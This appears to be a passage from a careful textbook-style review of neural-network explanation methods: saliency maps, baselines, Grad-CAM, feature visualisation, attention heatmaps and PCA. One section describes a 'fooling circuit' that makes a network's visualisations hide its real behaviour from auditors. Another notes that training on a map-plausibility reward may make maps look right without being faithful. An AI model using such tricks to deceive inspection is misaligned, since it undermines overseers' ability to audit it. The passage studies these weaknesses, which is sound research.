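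*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reports that LRP reduces to the gradient times the input when all the activation functions are piecewise linear, as in the spike detector. LRP therefore has the same difficulty with a flat output. For example, a network can compute min(1, x₁ + x₂) by starting from the constant 1 and subtracting a hidden unit that is active only when the sum is below 1. At (1, 1) that unit is inactive, so all the relevance goes to the constant and none to the two signs.

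Many programs modify the basic rule, for example by adding a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero, or by giving extra weight to positive contributions. The attributions also depend on how constants are treated. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. In their example, both networks output 1 for the input (3, 1). One computes 3 − 1 − 1 in a single step, where the first 1 is a constant and the second is x₂. The other subtracts the constant from x₁ in an earlier layer and then computes 2 − 1. If constants get no share of the relevance, the first network gives x₁ and x₂ the attributions 1.5 and −0.5, and the second gives 2 and −1. This difference might be informative to someone who wants to know how the network is built, but a user who only cares what the model does with an input has no reason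 to want it.

Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, also works backwards through the layers, but it divides up *changes* from a baseline. In the example with two signs, the hidden unit's activation fell from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the input, so DeepLIFT has a change to divide and gives each sign 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues' objection also applies to DeepLIFT.

### Choosing a baseline

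The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution. With a baseline of zeros, the first sample of the spike detector's signal (0.2, 1.0, 0.4) contributes −0.8. A flat baseline of 0.4 has a score of −1.2, which leaves a difference of 3.8 to explain, and integrated gradients divides it into 0.8, 3.0 and 0. The first sample's contribution is now positive because lowering this sample from 0.4 to 0.2 makes the peak stand out more. The third sample contributes nothing because it equals its baseline.

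Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. But any pixel that is black in the photograph then matches its baseline, so its attribution is zero however the network uses it. This might be harmless when the object is a white boat, but air is dark on a chest X-ray, and a collapsed lung appears as a dark area without the usual markings. With a black baseline, a heatmap could hardly highlight the area a radiologist would point to.

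Other baselines also have problems. Sarpong and Commey note that the average of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image networks, is a uniform grey picture unlike any photograph. Using many real images as baselines and averaging the results avoids this, but it compares the input with a mixture of cases that is hard to describe. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the same sequence, both of which a geneticist can interpret.

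A baseline can therefore be in domain terms even when the rest of the method is not. A radiologist might compare a scan with a healthy lung, but not with an all-black image. A map published without its baseline is incomplete, and Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of choices, such as the baseline, for researchers to report.

### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

The methods so far score individual pixels. Grad-CAM works on the much smaller grid of a late layer in a convolutional network and then stretches the result over the image. Each feature map k in that layer is a grid of activations, which the formulas call Aᵏ. The software takes the gradient of the class score s with respect to every cell of the map and averages these numbers to get one weight for the whole map. It then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

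αₖ = average over cells of ∂s/∂Aᵏ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose that in one cell a map that responds to fur has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and a map that responds to wheels has an activation of 3 and a weight of −1. The total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the cell appears blank, just like a cell with no activity, even though it contains strong evidence against the class.

Researchers usually use the last convolutional layer, which *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes as the expected best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, this layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The software interpolates between these 49 values to colour 50,176 pixels, which produces the smooth, rounded blobs in a Grad-CAM picture. Each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and its activation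 may depend on a wider area, so when the edge of a blob follows the edge of a tumour, the match is partly due to chance.

Grad-CAM is closer to contribution than to sensitivity because it multiplies gradients by activations. The link is exact for ResNet-50, which averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Before the software removes the negative cells, the grid therefore adds up to the class score, apart from a constant. In networks with more layers after the grid, the sum may not equal the score.

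### Why husky, and not shih-tzu?

All of these methods explain a number, which so far has been the score of one class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that users often have a more specific question. They classify saliency maps along two axes. A map can be pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and it can be about a single class or a group of classes ("why dog?").

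An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a network scores two breeds from the amount of fur and the pointedness of the ears:

husky = 4 × fur + 2 × ears

shih-tzu = 4 × fur − 1 × ears

The gradient of the husky score is 4 for fur and 2 for ears, so a map for "why husky?" is brightest on the fur. To explain why the network preferred husky to the other breed, we have to explain the difference between the two scores, whose gradient is 0 for fur and 3 for ears. Fur therefore helps explain the husky score but not the preference for husky. The map is correct, but a viewer who concludes from the bright fur that the network tells the breeds apart by their coats has misread it.

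Elisha and colleagues adapt existing methods in this way, replacing the class score with the difference between two scores or with the sum of the scores in a group. For the gradient and integrated gradients, the contrastive map is one class's map minus the other's. This works for Grad-CAM only if the negative values are kept, so they leave out the last step, which discards them. The subtraction would also help with the two near-identical heatmaps that Rudin printed, for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", because it would remove what they have in common.

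Explaining the *probability* of a class produces a contrastive map, even if the user didn't ask for a contrast. Because of softmax, the gradient of the husky probability compares husky with every other class, weighted by how probable each one is. If shih-tzu is the only other class with a substantial probability, the map will look much like the one for "why husky and not shih-tzu?"

Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods on four networks and three image collections. (They count integrated iterated attributions, or IIA, once for convolutional networks and once for transformers, so there are nine different methods.) For the contrastive question, they blacked out the highlighted pixels in steps from 10% to 90% of the image and measured how far the rival class overtook the original one. These are the scores on ImageNet, where higher is better:

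| ResNet-50 | Score | ViT-Base (a vision transformer) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | IIA | 20.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | Transformer Attribution | 18.47 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | Generic Attention Explainability | 18.24 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | Attention rollout | 14.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.48 | Grad-CAM for transformers | 12.49 |

IIA, which extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network, came first on all four of Elisha and colleagues' measures with every network and collection. On an older contrastive measure it came only third among the methods for convolutional networks, which they take as a sign that the older measure is flawed. They may be right, but three of them helped invent IIA, and a result that favours their own method on their own measures needs independent confirmation. The method they call "SHAP" is GradientSHAP, so its low score is weak evidence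 about Shapley values for whole regions of an image.

They also conclude that maps for groups are easier to get right than maps for single classes, because the group scores are higher. This is doubtful, since each measure has its own formula. One group measure averages the drop in probability over at least five classes. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so that average cannot exceed 20%, yet the reported values reach 46. These values must be on another scale, so it is not safe to compare them with the single-class scores.

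The taxonomy is more convincing than the ranking because it doesn't depend on any experiment. Anyone can apply it by writing the question under the map. Elisha and colleagues measured only the networks' outputs, so we still don't know whether viewers understand contrastive maps better.

### From numbers to colours

The same attributions can produce very different pictures. For example, the spike detector's gradient is (−4, 5, −4). If positive values are red and negative values are blue, the middle cell is red and its two neighbours are blue, which fairly represents a network that detects peaks. Many saliency maps instead show absolute values, here 4, 5 and 4, so the three cells look almost equally bright. If the software drops the negative values, as Grad-CAM does, only the middle cell is lit.

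Sundararajan and colleagues give an example from a network that grades eye disease in photographs of the retina. They overlaid positive attributions in green and negative ones in red on a grey copy of the photograph. The rims of the lesions were positive and the interiors negative, so they inferred that the network focuses on the boundaries. A map of absolute values would have highlighted the whole lesion. A specialist would probably have found that map more reassuring, but it would have hidden the difference between rim and interior.

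Taking absolute values also changes what SmoothGrad computes. If a pixel's gradient is +5 for half of the noisy copies and −5 for the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 5. The pixel is therefore either blank or among the brightest, depending on a setting that the caption may not mention. According to Sarpong and Commey, the absolute version is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

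A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so the software has to combine three attributions into one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, while Sundararajan and colleagues added the three together. A pixel with +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue scores 3 by the first method and 0 by the second.

The colour scale also affects which regions look important. Suppose four regions have attributions of 100, 5, 4 and 0. If the brightest colour stands for 100, the viewer sees one bright spot and almost nothing else. Software often clips extreme values, so that everything at or above some limit gets the brightest colour. With a limit of 5, three regions look important, and the region with an attribution of 100 looks the same as the one with 5. Neither map is false, but viewers need the colour bar to know which scale was used.

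Most programs also rescale each map to its own maximum. A map whose largest attribution is 0.001 then looks as vivid as one whose largest is 10, so readers can't compare two maps by eye. Miao and Matveev do state the scale of their heatmaps, which is 1 for the first block of the network and 0.01 for the fifth, so the same colour stands for a sensitivity a hundred times smaller in the fifth. They also merged the pixels into 4-by-4 squares to make the maps easier to read, which leaves 64 squares per image.

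Finally, the software has to combine the heatmap with the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues sometimes multiplied each pixel of the image by its attribution, so that important parts stay visible and the rest fades to black. The result looks natural, but a dark pixel stays dark however important it is. A transparent overlay leaves the object visible under the colours, so a viewer can easily mistake an outline in the photograph for part of the heatmap.

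### Transformers and vision-language models

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image becomes 196 tokens, so maps made from these tokens are again coarse grids that software has to enlarge. Gradients and integrated gradients still work on the pixels, but other methods use the attention weights between tokens. Attention rollout combines these weights across layers. Transformer Attribution also uses gradients and relevance propagation, which may be why it did better in Elisha and colleagues' test.

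Vision-language models take an image and a question and write an answer one token at a time, where a token is now a word or part of a word. Each token of the answer has its own score, so there is no single class score to explain. Each token can also have its own map, so a method that needs many runs per map soon becomes impractical. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no extra runs.

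The method relies on the fact that a transformer builds its result by addition. At every layer, each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) adds a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, including the image patches, to the position where the next word will appear. The software takes one patch's part of this sum and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the final result into word scores. This gives the amount that the patch added to the chosen word's score through that head. The software sums these amounts over all heads and layers, drops negative totals and shows the rest as a heatmap.

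This measures contribution, but only *direct* contribution. A patch can also affect the answer by changing another token that the model then uses, and the map leaves out this indirect contribution. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was small. However, the patches have usually passed through a separate vision transformer first, so the token for one patch may already contain information from others.

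Models that write out their reasoning before they answer need an extra step. Gong and colleagues multiply the attention from the image to the reasoning by the attention from the reasoning to the answer. The resulting map shows the parts of the image that reached the answer through the reasoning.

Gong and colleagues compared the basic map with six others on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how much less likely the model's original answer became. On a scale where 100 is the full image and 0 a blank one, deleting the basic map's top 5% of pixels in a set of captioned photographs lowered the score to 70.96, against 76.42 for the next best method. When they instead added pixels to a blank image, a rival method called TAM scored clearly higher with 15% of the pixels added (23.54 against 14.39). They accept that their maps may not be the most faithful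 available because they wanted maps that took little enough computation to use during training.

In training, Gong and colleagues rewarded the model for the share of the map that fell inside a box people had drawn around the relevant part of the image. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, this share rose from 19.26% to 30.08% on test images. A comparison model trained without the reward reached 25.32%. Gong and colleagues call the result better interpretability, but they trained the model to increase this share, which measures plausibility, or agreement with people. A model could also raise the share by moving only its direct contributions into the box, while information from the rest of the image still reached the answer indirectly.

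The answers improved by an average of 1.5% over the comparison model on nine sets of questions, so the training probably changed more than the maps. But Gong and colleagues ran their deletion test on the original model. A map that was reasonably faithful before the training may be less faithful afterwards, because the training favoured maps that look right.

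## Displays of hidden units and attention

A saliency map colours the input. Other displays show which hidden units inside the network are active, what kind of input activates a unit, or how a transformer distributes its attention. A hidden unit can be very active and still lower the network's score for the answer it gives, so a picture of the inside is not necessarily closer to the reason for an output than a saliency map is.

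In the toy spike detector, unit B has a higher activation than unit A (1.6 against 1.4), so a display of activations would give B the brighter colour. But B lowers the "spike" score, while A raises it. The display would correctly show that B is active, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network answered "spike" because B was active.

### Activations along a text

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of Linux. An LSTM has memory cells, each carrying a number from one character to the next. They picked a cell and coloured every character by the cell's value, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell switched on inside quotation marks. Another acted as a line-length counter, starting each line at a high value that fell with every character until the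 next line break. Other cells switched on inside comments in the code, or rose as the indentation grew deeper.

The quotation cell held its value through a passage of about 230 characters, although training had propagated errors back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells develop on shorter quotations and then work on longer ones.

Readers know what "inside a quotation" means, so this display is easier to understand than a list of activations. But the researchers supplied that description and chose cells with a clear pattern. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) warns that it is hard to draw definite conclusions from single cells, and that the method becomes less useful as networks get larger.

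Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, also found few individual units with a clear meaning in text and biological data, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. Their tool therefore works with the group of units that stay at or above the threshold throughout a phrase, and the user can also require that these units be below it just before or after the phrase. The tool draws each unit's activation as a line along the words. The shortage of individual units with a clear meaning is one reason for the later interest in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a combination of a few learned features.

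The tool ranks the matching phrases from the dataset and lists the best 50. Suppose the selected phrase switches on units 3, 8 and 20. A phrase that switches on exactly these three ranks first, one that also switches on unit 41 ranks below it, and one that switches on only units 3 and 8 ranks lower still.

An earlier prototype used a heatmap with a row for each unit. Strobelt and colleagues dropped it partly because viewers see neighbouring rows as related, although the order of the units is arbitrary. The lines avoid this problem but become hard to read with more than about 500 units.

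To check the tool on a case with a known answer, the researchers trained an LSTM on an artificial language of brackets nested up to four levels deep. When they selected the start of a fourth level, several units were active there and at other places of the same depth. With an LSTM trained on newspaper text, the tool returned only other noun phrases when they selected "a very marked improvement", and mainly verb phrases when they selected the start of a verb phrase.

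Strobelt and colleagues accept that the tool cannot confirm or deny a hypothesis of this kind. Outside the tool, they collected the pattern of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the text and plotted the patterns with PCA. The two types of phrase separated in the plot. This is decent evidence that the hidden units contain the distinction, but the network might not use it to predict the next word. Testing this would require changing those activations and seeing whether the predictions changed.

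The display can be useful even without an interpretation. A genomics researcher who used LSTMVis on a network for DNA sequences noticed that one layer was using very few of its units and that another had artefacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. Single units were easier to interpret in sequences with a regular structure. In a network trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, for example, one unit switched on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved.

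### The inputs that activate a unit most

Activations along one input don't show what a unit responds to in general, so researchers can run a collection of inputs through the network and display the ones that activate the unit most strongly. These are real inputs, so an expert can at least examine them like any others.

Real inputs have many properties at once, so it can be unclear which of them a unit responds to. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) gives the example of a unit whose strongest images all contain both a cat and a basketball. The unit may respond to cats, to basketballs, or only to the two together. The pixels on the boat's mast left the same uncertainty, but here the viewer has several images to compare and can look for one with a cat and no ball. If the collection has no such image, the viewer still can't tell which explanation is right.

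Feature visualisation builds an input from scratch through optimisation, so it does not rely on a collection of existing inputs. If the resulting image contains a cat but no ball, this suggests that the ball only appeared alongside cats in the collection.

### Climbing towards a maximum

Feature visualisation looks for the input x* at which a unit's activation a(x) is highest:

x* = arg max a(x)

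The software starts from a blank or random image and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the gradient:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. Simonyan and colleagues made their class images in this way, using a class score as a(x).

Unit A of the spike detector shows why the formula is not enough. Its weights are −1, 2 and −1, so the gradient of its weighted sum is (−1, 2, −1) everywhere. Ten steps from a signal of zeros, with a step size of 0.1, give the signal (−1, 2, −1) and a sum of 6. A hundred steps give (−10, 20, −10) and a sum of 60, and the sum keeps growing with every further step.

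Some restriction has to stop the climb, and the restriction affects the picture. If every sample must lie between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel, the climb ends at (0, 1, 0). If the software subtracts half the sum of the squared samples from the quantity it maximises, the climb ends at (−1, 2, −1). Both signals peak in the middle, but only the second dips at the sides.

For images, limiting brightness still leaves far too many solutions, most of which look like noise. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) attribute this to the gradient, which often has large components that change rapidly from pixel to pixel, while photographs mostly vary smoothly. Following the gradient therefore produces an off-distribution input that excites the unit but nobody can recognise. The same sensitivity means that invisible changes to a photograph can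 fool a network.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which means adding a penalty r(x) for images unlike photographs:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λ r(x)]

The penalty can be, for example, the total difference between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. Some programs blur the image slightly at each step or randomly shift it by a few pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi represent the image as a mixture of coarse and fine waves and apply the gradient to the waves instead of the pixels. They also randomly transform the image before each step, for instance by rotating or rescaling it, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

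Regularisation makes the picture recognisable, but the picture then partly reflects what the researchers think images should look like. A viewer can't tell from the picture which parts come from the unit and which from the regularisation.

### Fences, hands and chest X-rays

The pictures can still give useful hints about what a network has learned. Carloni made them for an image network with 1,000 classes. The pictures for "hammer" and "nail" contained fingers and hands, and the one for "llama" contained a diamond-mesh fence. Photographs of hammers often include a hand, and many photographs of llamas come from zoos, so the network may have learned to use a fence as evidence for a llama. The picture doesn't show that a fence determined any particular classification, but a developer could test whether the network still recognizes llamas in an open field.

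Carloni next tried chest X-rays, which can't be judged by the common sense that tells us a fence is not part of a llama. He trained networks to recognise whether a scan contained an abnormal finding and whether the patient was male or female. Accuracy for sex was 79.79% when he trained only the last layer and 95.81% when he retrained the whole network. The images for the output units were hard to interpret in the first case and even more abstract in the second. They gave no clue to how the network recognised the patient's sex.

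Carloni then added penalties based on properties of X-rays, including their left-right symmetry, typical brightness distribution and characteristic noise. The images were generally no easier to interpret. He suggests that chest X-rays look so alike that a network has to use subtle differences, which seems plausible. If so, feature visualisation produces the fewest domain terms in the fields where a lay viewer cannot supply them.

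### A unit with two behaviours

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether these pictures accurately represent the units. They first built networks designed to produce false pictures.

Their "fooling circuit" replaces a unit F, which responds to feathers, with a new unit A. A behaves just like F on photographs, but during feature visualisation it behaves like another unit, D, which responds to donuts. A small classifier, E, switches A between the two behaviours by outputting 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Separating the two kinds of image is easy because feature visualisation starts from random noise and the image looks artificial at every step.

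Two intermediate units do the rest. In a simple version, with a large constant k:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of a feather gives D an activation of 1, F an activation of 8 and E an activation of 1. Then B is max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and C is 8, so A is 8. Now suppose a synthetic image gives D an activation of 3, F an activation of 0.5 and E an activation of 0. Then B is 3 and C is max(0, 0.5 − 100) = 0, so A is 3. During visualisation, the gradient passes only through D, the donut unit, so the optimisation produces an image of a donut.

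Geirhos and colleagues altered Inception-V1, a well-known image network, so that the visualization of every unit in its last layer showed another unit's picture, or even the *Mona Lisa*. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier occasionally mistook a photograph for a synthetic image.

An auditor who can inspect the network's connections might notice the extra classifier, but another method doesn't need one. It works because synthetic images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. If photographs never raise a unit above 10 but visualisation raises it to 50, an added unit can stay silent up to 10 and control the visualisation above that. The researchers used such silent units to make all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce almost the same picture, without changing the network's accuracy.

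Geirhos and colleagues imagine a company that uses these tricks to hide something from a regulator, but concede that this may rarely be plausible. The networks are mainly proof that a unit's picture can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

### Does a synthetic cat activate the same units as a real one?

In their next experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used an unmodified network. They reasoned that if a synthetic "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

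They tested this on the output units of an ordinary Inception-V1, where the right class for each unit is known. At every layer, they recorded the activations for two images and computed their rank correlation, which is high when the same units are most active for both images. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average similarity between two photographs of different classes. For example, if two photographs of cats had a correlation of 0.5 at some layer, and photographs of a cat and an aeroplane had 0.2, a synthetic cat with a correlation of 0.35 to real cats would score 0.5.

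The synthetic images scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthetic cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a flower or a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Low scores appeared even in layers that researchers usually associate with parts of objects, where differences matter more than in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which goes a bit too far. A picture crammed with cat faces could differ from any photograph and still contain something the network uses, just as the network might use the llama's fence. But the result means that a viewer cannot assume this. It covers only one network and one way of making the pictures, although other measures of similarity led to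 the same result.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues examined mathematically whether a better version of the technique could solve the problem. They treated "understanding a unit" as being able to predict its activation for a new input. They assumed that the viewer has the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and the values of both activations, which is more than real software can deliver.

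Without any theory, a viewer can guess the midpoint of the activation range. If activations run from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 is off by at most 0.5. The main theorem is that, for many kinds of unit, no way of reading the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error. A companion theorem is that the viewer cannot be sure whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

A unit with just two pixels as its input shows why. Suppose each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and compare these two units:

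f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The units f and g both have a minimum of 0 when both pixels are black and a maximum of 1 when both pixels are white. Their visualisations are therefore identical, and a viewer can't tell from the pictures alone which unit they belong to. But for an image with x₁ white and x₂ black, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

The negative results also hold for neural networks in general, for networks trained on data, and for functions that only rise as their inputs rise. The viewer can answer the high-or-low question if they know a limit on how fast the activation can change, but only when that limit is small. The full guarantee holds for a constant or a straight-line function of one input.

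The theorems describe worst cases. They show that every way of reading the pictures fails for some unit, but they don't establish how often this happens in networks that people train in practice. They also leave out the information a viewer has from knowing what llamas and photographs look like. The researchers reach a similar conclusion, that the pictures become reliable only with strong additional knowledge about the network. They recommend using feature visualisation to find hypotheses, not to confirm them.

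### Making the pictures more like photographs

Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward, either making stronger assumptions about the network or departing radically from maximising activations. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, do something like the second, although they did not design their method as a reply. The method starts with photographs of a class, or with patches of photographs that strongly activate a hidden unit, and records the activations they produce in several layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until the activations it produces have a similar distribution.

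To compare two distributions, the software sorts both lists of activations and matches them in order. Suppose a feature map has activations of 0, 1, 2 and 9 for a typical photograph, and 0, 9, 9 and 9 for a synthetic image that repeats one pattern everywhere. After matching, the differences are 0, 8, 7 and 0, so the software reduces the repetition. For hidden units, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, using layer-wise relevance propagation. The weighting is meant to keep out the grass around a bird when the unit responds only to the beak.

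Görgün and colleagues tested whether the original network assigned each synthetic image to the right class, and whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, could name it. They also computed a distance between the synthetic images and real ones, based on activations in a late layer. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Images | Original network correct (%) | CLIP correct (%) | Distance from real images (lower is better) |
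|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.11 | – |
| VITAL | 99.90 | 66.62 | 58.79 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 29.90 | 35.76 |
| MACO | 29.43 | 12.87 | 360.74 |
| Fourier | 21.30 | 6.73 | 422.44 |

The low scores of MACO and Fourier are surprising, because these methods optimise an image for one class and the network then usually assigns it to another. VITAL avoids this problem, and CLIP recognises VITAL's images almost as often as it recognises photographs. The distance measure is weaker evidence for VITAL, since VITAL optimises something very similar, and DeepInversion does better on that measure anyway.

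VITAL would probably also score better on the similarity check of Geirhos and colleagues, at least in the layers it matches, but its makers did not run that check. They did place images of five dog breeds on a t-SNE map of activations, and VITAL's images fell among the photographs of the right breed. But that map used the last layer before the output, and even the older pictures had some similarity to photographs in late layers.

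Making the picture resemble photographs also has a drawback, because the picture then depends on the reference photographs as well as on the unit. If most photographs of llamas contain a fence, matching their activations could put a fence in the picture even if the network made no use of fences. The weighting by relevance should reduce this effect if the relevance scores are correct.

### Synthetic images or real ones?

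If synthetic images are best when they look like photographs, researchers could perhaps just show photographs. A good test would show some people synthetic images and others the photographs that activate a unit most, then ask everyone which of two new photographs activates it more strongly. This would measure how well people can predict the unit's response, whereas asking whether a picture looks clear measures only how much they like it.

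Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well a picture fitted a given word, and how well a picture for a hidden unit fitted photographs that strongly activate it. Participants also described pictures in their own words, and software compared the descriptions with the correct class. Pictures made with VITAL did best on all three tasks. The free descriptions are the most convincing evidence, because nobody had told the participants what to see. But the hidden-unit task uses the photographs as its standard, so it cannot show whether the synthetic images are a better or worse guide than the photographs.

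Geirhos and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Borowski and colleagues (2021) and Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of the synthetic images. They recommend always showing real examples as well, but add that someone with access to the network can manipulate those too.

### Attention as a heatmap

Attention weights look more like an explanation than activations do, because they are part of the calculation and already say how much each position counts. The formula for one attention head is:

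output = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the information from position i, and the weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Some recurrent networks also apply attention to their hidden states. A heatmap colours each word or time step by its weight.

Suppose a model judges film reviews, and one attention head gives "film" a weight of 0.7 and "excellent" a weight of 0.3. If the values at these positions are 0 and 10, the head's output is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. All of it comes from "excellent", although "film" has the brighter colour in a heatmap of the weights. The heatmap shows only the weights, but a word's contribution to the prediction also depends on the values and on what later layers do with the output.

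Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights in text models with gradients and with the change in the output after leaving out each word. The weights did not correlate strongly with either measure, but the two measures correlated well with each other.

They also looked for different attention weights that would give almost the same output. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within a small margin. They found such weights, and argued that if two very different heatmaps fit the same prediction, it is hard to call either one the explanation.

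In the film review, for example, if both positions had a value of 3, the output would be 3 with any weights. The values at different positions in a recurrent network can easily be similar, because each hidden state contains information about earlier words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the search computes separate alternative weights for each text. A trained model has to produce its weights by a rule that works for every text, and weights tuned to one text do not show that another such rule exists. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones.

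*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes models trained to keep their predictions while using very different attention weights. This worked for classifying texts, but the same method failed to produce different weights for answering questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Perhaps these tasks leave the model less freedom in where it directs its attention, although the failure doesn't prove that no alternative weights exist.

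Much of the dispute depends on whether an explanation has to be the only one possible, which seems too strict a requirement. If a patient has two signs of a disease, and either is enough for the diagnosis, then the diagnosis has two correct explanations. Attention weights may disagree with gradients because gradients measure sensitivity, while attention is closer to one part of a word's contribution. Their disagreement with the results of leaving out words is more damaging, since many people read the heatmap as showing which words the output needed.

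A model's attention weights should count as an explanation of its output only if a test on that model shows that the output depends on the positions they highlight. Jain and Wallace did not prove that attention can never explain an output, nor did their critics prove that it usually does.

### When the weights point the wrong way

*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) runs such a test on models that predict a person's next action from a list of past ones. The task is to predict whether someone will watch a short video for at least 18 seconds in the KuaiRand dataset, and which film someone will choose next in the MovieLens dataset.

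The researchers ranked the past actions by score, from most to least important, and divided them into 20 groups. They blanked out one group at a time and recorded the predicted probability. If the scores are faithful, the probability should be lowest when the highest-scoring group is missing, so the correlation between score and probability should be close to −1. A correlation near +1 means that the actions with the highest scores matter least to the prediction.

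One study compared attention tracing with Grad-SAM. Attention tracing combines the attention weights across layers, while Grad-SAM also multiplies the weights by the gradient of the output, much as Grad-CAM does with feature maps. SASRec and BERT4Rec are two transformers designed for recommendation.

| Model | Method | KuaiRand, 100 actions | KuaiRand, 1,000 actions | MovieLens, 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
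| Plain transformer | Attention tracing | +0.930 | +0.178 | −0.951 |
| Plain transformer | Grad-SAM | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| SASRec | Attention tracing | +0.375 | +0.142 | −0.032 |
| SASRec | Grad-SAM | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
| BERT4Rec | Attention tracing | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| BERT4Rec | Grad-SAM | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |

Pandey and colleagues call attention tracing dependent on the architecture, but the plain transformer went from almost perfectly faithful on MovieLens to almost perfectly reversed on KuaiRand. The data and the task therefore matter as well, and a good result for one model on one dataset says little about the same kind of model elsewhere. (The paper's appendix says that the researchers trained SASRec and BERT4Rec only on MovieLens, which is hard to reconcile with their scores on KuaiRand. The reversal in the plain transformer doesn't depend on those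 scores.)

Adding the gradient helped in every case, which fits the example of the film review, since the gradient takes into account what the rest of the network does with each position. Grad-SAM did well except on the plain transformer with 1,000 actions. Pandey and colleagues think that attention spreads more evenly as histories get longer, so that the weights no longer single anything out. But SASRec and BERT4Rec use the same kind of attention, and Grad-SAM did very well on them at the same length, so something particular to the plain transformer probably plays a part.

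The test is also more lenient, or at least less direct, than it looks. The scores come from one network and the probabilities from another with the same design, which the researchers trained on histories with random gaps so that it would be familiar with blanked-out actions. The two networks may have learned somewhat different things. And the probabilities are averages over all the test histories, so even a correlation of −0.95 doesn't guarantee that the heatmap for a given person's history is right.

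## Two-dimensional maps and diagrams that keep every variable

A heatmap covers one case at a time, while a map of points can show thousands. Each case starts as a list of numbers, such as its original measurements or its activations in a hidden layer. A language model can turn a news article into 1,024 such numbers. PCA and t-SNE reduce these to two in very different ways.

### From many numbers to two

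PCA makes each axis a weighted sum of the original variables. The first axis is the direction in which the cases vary most, and the second is the direction in which they vary most among those at right angles to the first.

Suppose heart rate and temperature tend to rise together in a group of patients, while oxygen saturation varies independently. If we measure each variable in standard deviations from its mean, the first axis is 0.71 × heart rate + 0.71 × temperature, and the second is oxygen saturation. A patient with an average temperature and a heart rate 2 standard deviations above the mean scores 1.4 on the first axis. So does a patient with an average heart rate and a temperature 2 standard deviations above the mean. If their oxygen saturation is the same, the two patients appear at the same point on the map, although one has a racing heart and the other has a fever.

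A PCA map can bring points closer together but never move them further apart. Two patients who are far apart on the map therefore differ, but two who are close together may not be alike.

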